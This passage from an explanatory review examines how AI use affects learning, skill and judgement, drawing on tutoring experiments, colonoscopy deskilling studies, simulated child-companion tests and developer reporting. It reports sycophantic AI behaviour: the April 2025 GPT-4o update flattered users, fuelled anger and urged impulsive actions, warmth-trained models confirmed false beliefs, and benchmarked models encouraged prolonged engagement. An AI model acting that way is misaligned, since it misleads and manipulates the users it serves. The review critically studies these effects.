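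Models generally did well on privacy, which scored highest of the 14 areas in both columns. These scores cover what a model says when, for instance, a user asks for help violating someone's privacy, but not what the company does with the conversation afterwards. Testing whether a model leaks its training data takes a different kind of benchmark. Models avoided messages that might draw the user into further conversation only 1.7% of the time, one of the weakest results elsewhere in ImpactBench. This matters for privacy because people who keep talking probably reveal more, so a model could score well on privacy while helping its maker collect a longer record of someone's life.

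### Thirty days with a simulated child

Six turns are too few for a habit to form. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) simulated 30 days of use instead. The simulated users fell into four age groups, from 3–6 to 19–29, and had low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability. Six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the companion. The researchers defined six risks for each age group, such as a toy letting a small child believe it is alive. These combinations gave 432 trials, or 12,960 simulated days, with at most seven exchanges a day.

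Several AI models run each simulated child. Numbers between 0 and 1 represent aspects of the child's mental state, such as separation anxiety. Each day, one model turns the numbers into an inner monologue, and another uses the monologue to speak as the child. The companion, which has access to memories of earlier days, replies. In the evening, a "director" model reads the conversation and raises or lowers each number by up to 0.2.

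GPT-4.1 then scores the companion's conduct that day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If a child offers the companion a hamburger, a reply thanking the child for the delicious meal earns a 1, while one explaining that the companion is a robot and runs on electricity earns a 3. When a day scores 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 looks for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off the days when they were given.

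The companions' average scores were lowest for young adults (2.64) and children aged 3–6 (2.91), and were about 3.17 for the two age groups in between. The companions handled explicit dangers and sensitive data relatively well, but did worse at encouraging independence and discouraging too much trust in what they said.

The age pattern may come from the study's design. Shen and colleagues picked the most convincing model to simulate each age group. They used three models for the four groups, and GPT-4o simulated both the youngest children and the young adults, the two groups with the lowest scores. The risks and scoring rules also differed by age, so the scores can't show which age group is most at risk.

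Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns. They base this on the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day 1. That share is 100% on day 1 by definition, and fell to between 37.5% and 55.6% by day 30, depending on the model.

A fall of that size can happen without any deterioration. Suppose a companion never changes, and scores 4 on a random 60% of days and 3 on the others. In the 40% of trials that start with a 3, the average can never drop below its starting point. In the other 60%, which start with a 4, the first 3 pulls the average below 4 permanently. By day 30, almost exactly 40% of trials remain. Some of the real companions may have become less safe over the month, but this measure can't distinguish that from ordinary variation. Plotting the average score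 for each day would be more informative.

The simulated child's behavior is even weaker evidence. She becomes more attached to her companion because the director model raises a number, based on its instructions and whatever it learned about children in training. A real child might get bored with the companion, leave it at her grandmother's house or tell her father what it said. Three experts checked the judge's scores for 100 simulated episodes and largely agreed with them, but this supports the scoring of the companion, not the realism of the child.

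Simulation is still useful for finding bad replies. Researchers can have a simulated distressed 14-year-old talk to a possibly dangerous AI companion for a month, which would be unethical with a real child. A toy company that finds its toy claiming to be hungry can fix this before anyone buys it, without knowing how much harm the claim would have done. To learn from simulations how children change, researchers would need to compare simulated children with real ones over the same period.

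### An update that passed its tests

A developer can also miss behaviour that it could have tested for. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

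OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Company experts also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought it seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025) quoted the company's account on his blog and took it as more evidence that the whole industry runs on "vibes".

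OpenAI later admitted that the experts had noticed something important. It wrote that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior" and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because people often like being agreed with, this rewarded the model for agreeing with them. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together made the model sycophantic. The company also conceded, in a statement reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

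Flattery is fairly easy to test for, although the GPT-4o case is sometimes taken to show that testing before release doesn't work. A tester can give a model a bad business plan and see whether it praises the plan. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises OpenAI's similar lesson as testing personality problems like any other safety risk. Effects that users can't see are more worrying. OpenAI caught the flattery quickly because users could see it, but if an update slightly weakened their judgement over two years, they might give it a thumbs-up every day and never complain.

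Standard benchmarks can miss changes that make a model less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five language models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. On tasks such as answering factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A company that checked only those scores would conclude that it had changed just the tone, and the extra errors would reach the users who are perhaps least inclined to question them.

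### What developers publish

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these checks a company has run. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

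The sampling method explains part of the contrast. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a study with nothing to report would seldom have entered the sample. They took the developers' reports from model releases, whether or not the reports mentioned the topic. The developers' low scores are still informative, because a vague mention is enough for a score of 1. On privacy, Google averaged 1.27, OpenAI 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11. The 22 models in the sample that came out in the second quarter of 2025 averaged zero.

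A low score doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, since it may not have published the results. But interviews with developers suggest that many evaluations never happen. One employee of a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The survey left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, because these depend on how people use a model. None of its seven topics covers learning, skill or judgement. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without publishing anything about how its model affects people's thinking.

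### From conduct to effects on people

All of these tests measure a model's conduct. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a metric on supporting agency does not show that a model makes anyone more independent. If a chatbot passes the test by refusing to write an essay, the student may get the essay from another chatbot and learn nothing. A student might also learn a good deal from a chatbot that fails the test by writing the essay, if the student takes the essay apart to see how the argument works.

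Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Doctors treat high blood pressure partly because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A benchmark score needs the same kind of evidence. Researchers could randomly give pupils one of two versions of a tutor, identical except that one scores well on scaffolding and the other gives answers, and later test everyone without AI. If the pupils with the better-scoring tutor did no better, the metric would be a poor guide to learning, even if a judge could score it reliably.

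Researchers have started to link flattery by AI to its effects on people. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a study in *Science* of people with real, unresolved conflicts. Sycophantic AI left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A comparable study of privacy would measure how much people disclose to models with different benchmark scores, and would also have to track what happens to the records.

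Comparing the users of existing models would be cheaper but much less informative. With only ten models, the correlation between benchmark scores and users' outcomes would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People also choose their own chatbots, so a model with a good score might just attract more careful users. Researchers would also need to check that a model behaves the same way with real users as with simulated ones, which are more persistent than most people and don't have to take exams.

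## Short experiments on learning and thinking

Experiments with real people, unlike tests with simulated users, can measure how well a person does a task once the AI is gone. In most of them, researchers randomly assign participants to practise a task with or without access to AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a clear difference in their test scores is good evidence that access to the AI caused it.

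Such an experiment measures two outcomes, which can change in opposite directions. Assisted performance is how well people do while they have the AI, and it partly reflects what the AI can do. Unassisted performance is a better guide to what people have learned. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against reading the gap between the two as a loss of skill. A woman who adds up bills correctly 95% of the time with a calculator and 70% without it may have been right 70% of the time before she owned one. To find out whether the calculator affected her skill, researchers would have to compare her with similar people who practised without one, and test everyone without a calculator. Even then, a lower score could mean that she improved less than they did, rather than that she got worse.

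### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the main school experiment. It took place in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty 9th, 10th and 11th grade classes. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the ones they had just practised.

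The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A third group had a guarded tutor that ran on the same model, with added instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The instructions also included the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

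*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed results. The table puts them on a 100-point scale and adds the estimated effects to the averages of the classes that had only books. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score | Effect on exam score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
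| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison group) |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

In relative terms, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, an effect size of about 0.2. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. Its pupils scored 33 points lower in the exam than in practice, by far the biggest drop of the three groups, but they did not do measurably worse in the exam than pupils who used books. Treating that drop as a loss of learning is the mistake Trattner warns about.

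The plain chatbot answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. They found no clear sign of this for logic errors and a weak sign for arithmetic errors. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that many used the chatbot as a crutch. This is plausible, but unlike the chatbot, the guarded tutor both withheld answers and had the right ones, so the experiment can't show how much each difference helped.

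Pupils who used the plain chatbot learned less but did not think they had, and those who used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension for about 15 minutes. Those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a side panel. It already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. Liu and colleagues used skipping as their measure of persistence.

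| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / comparison group | Effect size (95% interval) | Skipped: AI group / comparison group | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% / 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
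| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% / 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass that threshold by copying. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the comparison group with stronger members. They acknowledge the problem, and used a short pretest to decide whom to exclude from the second experiment. The effect on solving then fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

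The evidence on persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence on performance. Skipping problems is also a narrow measure of persistence. A person on a fixed fee who has just lost a helpful tool may skip a fraction problem out of annoyance but still work hard at something she cares about. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

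### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were already competent in their field but had to learn something new. The 52 participants, most of them professional or freelance programmers, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. All participants then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

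The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic, which supported the research through a fellowship, both report a gap of 17. The effect size was 0.74, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 for a sample of this size, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

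The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference. If they are right, the AI group got less of the practice that best prepares someone to check code written by AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People who handed the coding to the assistant, or kept asking it to fix their mistakes, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only conceptual questions, averaged between 65% and 86%. These differences are large, but each pattern had only two to seven people, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. The people who asked better questions may have been more curious programmers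 who would have learned more anyway.

### Puzzles with help at a price

The same difficulty affects a logic-puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. The 124 adults in the analysis had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that revealed the correct position of one object per request and never made a mistake. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to a group that had no help, a group that lost 0.1 points per request or a group that lost 0.18 points per request.

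The randomised comparison gave a weak result. Between the first and last phases, people without help sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with costly help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. Wu and colleagues report the difference between no help and cheap help at p < 0.10 in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. There was a clearer difference in the last phase, when the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-help group took 92, though all three groups were about equally accurate.

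Wu and colleagues' more quotable findings depend on who chose to ask for help. People who asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute afterwards, compared with 3.86 for those who didn't ask. People who spent more of the middle phase working alone also improved more, while the number of requests made no difference after adjusting for initial ability. This fits the idea that help does harm when it replaces thinking. But someone who was tired or bored could also have asked for help early and improved little, and Wu and colleagues say the link between working alone and improvement is not evidence of cause.

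### Feedback on one's own use

Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning something that changes how people use the AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did this in an online experiment with 704 British adults, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

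After each practice problem, one group received short feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for next. The feedback did not tell them to ask for less help. A second group saw a points system that gave 10 points for a correct answer without AI or with guidance only, and 1 point if they had requested the complete answer. A third group got both the feedback and the points system, a fourth had the assistant alone and a fifth had no AI.

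Feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would request a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned in advance, but two-sided tests would have given p-values of 0.052 and 0.060, so the finding needs replication. Feedback also did little more than bring people back to the level of those who never had AI, who solved 65% of the test problems. People with feedback solved 67%, and those with the assistant alone solved 62%.

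The points system had no clear effect on either outcome. It made people use the assistant less, but they still mostly asked for complete answers when they did use it. Telling people what their habits mean may therefore work better than charging them for help, at least when the charge is in points they can't spend.

### Brain recordings

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) added brain recordings to an essay-writing experiment. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, using a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Chatbot users were worse at quoting from the essays they had just written. They also had lower connectivity in their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from sensors on the scalp.

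Connectivity here is a statistical measure of how closely signals from different places rise and fall together. It does not measure the brain's physical wiring, and a low value is not a sign of damage. Pasting in a paragraph is a different task from composing one, so people doing the two should show different brain activity while they work. To show a lasting change, researchers would have to find that the difference remained when everyone did the same task without AI.

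The experiment tried something close to this in a final session, in which people switched conditions, but only 18 volunteers took part. People who return after months may differ from those who don't, and 18 are too few to divide into groups and compare precisely. Liu and colleagues also list the whole experiment among earlier work limited by small samples, and Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that it does not establish permanent changes in the brain. The poor recall is easier to interpret, since people remember less of a text they didn't compose, but it is weak evidence that they have become worse at writing.

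### Experiments in which AI helped or did no harm

Other experiments found that AI improved learning. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a randomised trial in an undergraduate physics course, where students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. This is a demanding comparison because students in active-learning classes already work on problems instead of just listening.

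In a randomised experiment in higher education, Reyes found that access to AI that wasn't built as a tutor improved learning, and that the gains were still there a week later. The students' essays were hardly better while they had AI, but were better in style and relevance when they wrote unaided a week later. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. Students who asked the AI for explanations of concepts had gained more a week later than students who had it write text for them, though the students had again chosen how to use it.

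*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an older experiment with 274 people, found learning gains of 17% with maths help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some researchers detected no effect on later skill. Maier and colleagues had predicted that people with the plain assistant would do worse on the test than people without AI, but the difference of 3 percentage points was not significant (effect size about −0.1, 95% interval roughly −0.3 to 0.1). This interval includes the effect size of −0.20 from Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other. In a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024), cited by Trattner, AI helped people while they used it, but the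 researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards.

UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* provides weaker evidence. An economics professor taught two sections of one course for a semester and encouraged AI use in only one, which had 29 students. Students in that section reported more engagement and confidence, but their exam scores were no better. A semester is unusually long for this kind of research, but with classes this small, a moderate benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed.

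### Why the results differ

The disagreement is probably due in good part to differences in how much of the work the AI does. The best evidence comes from Bastani and colleagues' two tutors and Maier and colleagues' feedback, because people were randomly assigned to a version in both cases. Comparisons between people who chose to ask for answers and people who chose to ask for hints point the same way but are less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. That can hardly be a benefit of AI, and it suggests that they were better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The pretest had only three easy problems, so it may have missed such a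 difference.

Maier and colleagues found that participants who were less confident in their ability, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking less, requested more complete answers and did worse on the test. If this holds in schools, an assistant that is harmless on average could still hold back the pupils who most need to practise.

Small details of the set-up may also have mattered. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning, but Maier and colleagues told participants in advance that they would take a test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise. This may be why fewer than 40% of the people with the plain assistant in Maier and colleagues' study ever requested a complete answer. Another possible reason is that the assistant gave answers only to people who explicitly asked.

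The results also depend on what the comparison group does. ChatGPT looks helpful compared with no help at all, and an AI tutor can look helpful compared with a class. In the experiments that found harm, the comparison group mostly spent the same time solving problems alone, which is an effective way to learn. A chatbot may therefore set back a pupil who would otherwise have practised maths for an hour, but help one who would have given up and watched television.

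The experiments tested different things, and none tested general thinking ability. Bastani and colleagues set problems close to the ones pupils had practised, Shen and Tamkin tested understanding of a new tool, and Wu and colleagues found their clearest difference in speed. The results support the fairly narrow claim that people who let AI do the practice learn less of what they were practising.

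### Years, children and permanent access

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, and most tested people on the same day. Even the pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study had only four sessions, each followed immediately by its exam. That is too few to show whether the loss would fade or grow over a school year. To study longer periods, researchers have mostly had to rely on field data, such as how often doctors find growths during colonoscopies.

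The youngest participants in the main experiments were in the 9th grade. Adults who practise fractions are mostly refreshing what they learned at school, while a nine-year-old is learning them for the first time. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions matter even though a calculator can do them, because pupils who haven't mastered them cannot go on to algebra. The concern is reasonable, but a 15-minute session with adults can't test it.

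Researchers who test people without AI also assume that those people will sometimes have to work without it, or at least check its work. For some skills that may not be true. An accountant loses little by forgetting long division, but she still needs to notice when a set of accounts looks wrong, however good her software is. To measure that ability directly, researchers could leave the AI on during the final test, plant mistakes in its answers and count how many each group catches. Shen and Tamkin asked similar questions about finding errors, but their participants answered them without AI.

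Permanent access to AI also makes it harder to keep a comparison group that doesn't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. Checking recordings is practical for an hour-long experiment but hardly for one that lasts a school year.

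## Field studies, cohorts and surveys of effects over years

Most evidence on months or years of AI use comes from hospitals, workplaces and schools. Studies there measure outcomes that matter in themselves, such as whether a doctor finds a growth or a pupil gets into university. But researchers rarely decide who uses the AI and when, so they have to rule out other explanations for any change they find.

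### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known field study of deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so a fall in the rate raises concern for patients as well as about skill.

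Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and the clinics used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations that they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

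A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

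The fall also varied between clinics, from 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two with the highest initial rates to about 1 and 4 at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, no better than the 28.4% they had managed before they had AI, even though randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. A heavier workload or a change in patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI after its introduction. Deskilling would too, if AI made up for only part of the lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

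Data from the same months at similar clinics without AI would help to decide between these explanations. If detection at those clinics had fallen by 4 points, only 2 of the 6 points lost in Poland could be attributed to AI. Researchers call this calculation a difference-in-differences.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' skill at finding polyps after a period of using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-tested measure than adenoma detection.

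| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. Osmani similarly doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

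The Norwegian result is not precise enough to rule out a loss. Its 95% interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

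The evidence for deskilling in medicine is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues. They call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

### Cancer specialists and other professionals

Many skills have no measure like the adenoma detection rate, so researchers rely on what workers notice about themselves. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The AI drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should get, and specialists review and adjust it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff described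 their thinking as they worked.

The AI did well on the usual measures, with planning 15% faster and staff feeling more confident, but after a few months some staff began to worry. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Interviews and observation can't establish Ehsan and colleagues' conclusion that clinicians' manual skills atrophied. That would take a comparison of plans that the same specialists made without AI at the start and end of the year, ideally alongside plans by colleagues who never had the AI. During the study, the researchers also added a display of who had made each earlier decision and why, so the study doesn't show what would have happened without the display.

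Still, the study found a worry that wouldn't have shown up in the hospital's figures on speed and plan quality, and it suggests measuring things like how long specialists look at a plan before approving it. Workers' own impressions may also understate a loss, since the Turkish pupils who learned less with a plain chatbot didn't notice that they had.

Two workplace studies described by Riva and colleagues measured performance directly. In one, a company gradually gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, who then resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. When the system went down, the agents kept part of that gain. Because they couldn't have prepared for the outage, this suggests that they had learned from the assistant, which the company had trained on text from its best performers. In the other study, a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers'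 drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the advantage was concentrated among the senior lawyers and the juniors showed no average gain, so the people AI helps most at work may not be the ones who learn most from it.

### Four weeks of checking the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people get better at spotting fake news by discussing it with a chatbot. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 adults judged whether four news items were real, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

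The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. The paper's main result is that their accuracy on the new items, tested without the chatbot immediately afterwards, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of that decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so it is unclear whether skill declined at all. Rani and colleagues accept that the larger drop at the end of each session may come partly from tiredness or short-term dependence, and that people seem to have recovered between sessions.

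As Trattner notes, the study also had no group that practised for four weeks without AI. Such a group might have declined too, for instance out of boredom. The final analysis excluded 38 of the 105 people who started, because they had dropped out or failed attention checks. The study gives fairly good evidence that four weeks of AI help taught people little, but only weak evidence that it made them worse.

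### Why children are the hardest case

Effects on children may take years to appear, which makes them harder to study than effects on doctors, whose detection rates can change within months. If a chatbot answers a four-year-old's many questions, any effect on her reading might not show until she is eight.

Age at exposure may matter as well. Some abilities have sensitive periods, stages of development in which experience affects them more than it would earlier or later. Early childhood is such a period for language, and other abilities may have different periods. Researchers can therefore learn little from a trial with 15-year-olds about how talking toys affect toddlers.

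Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of a child's age, year of birth and the year of the test. Ten-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds tested in 2026 differ in age, but also in how old they were when chatbots appeared and when schools closed during the pandemic. Comparing ten-year-olds tested in 2021 with ten-year-olds tested in 2026 keeps age the same, but mixes the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed in those five years. Following one group from age ten to fifteen mixes the effects of AI with those of growing up. No choice of ages and dates solves this, because the year of a test is always the year of birth plus the child's age. Researchers need to compare children of the same age in the same year who differ in their use of AI.

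Children who don't use AI are getting harder to find, and they are unusual in other ways. Their parents may be strict or poor, or the children may like doing their own homework. Any of these could affect a child's development.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in research on older technologies. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) describes many studies in which young children with more screen time had weaker attention. Screen time may weaken attention, but parents may also give tablets to children who are already restless. Only 21 of the 584 empirical studies in the review concerned AI. Almost all of these studied adults and university students, and they relied heavily on self-reports. The review's searches ended in August 2025 and looked only for harms, so the count is out of date and doesn't represent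 all research on AI.

### Thirty months in Chinese schools

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. According to the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the pupils lived in one Chinese county and had started using AI on their own.

After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished it about 30% faster. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% for high school and 24% for college, and these losses took about two years to reach their full size. The delay may be because entrance exams cover several years of work, most of which a recent adopter would have learned without AI.

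Pupils adopted AI at different times, so Strömberg and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences design, with pupils who had not yet started as the comparison group. This design controls for fixed differences between pupils, such as ability, and for changes that affect everyone, such as a harder exam.

It can't remove the effect of a change in a pupil's life that coincides with adoption. A boy who loses interest in school might start copying his homework from a chatbot, but his exam scores would probably have fallen anyway. Researchers can check for this by looking at whether adopters' scores were already falling in the months before they started using chatbots.

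The long-run estimates also depend on an unusual group. In a 30-month study that began in 2022, only pupils who adopted AI in roughly the first six months could have used it for two years by the end. These early adopters may have been especially keen to avoid homework, or especially curious. The study is much stronger evidence than a one-time survey, but losses of around 20% are so large that researchers should try to reproduce them elsewhere before assuming they are typical.

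### PISA 2025

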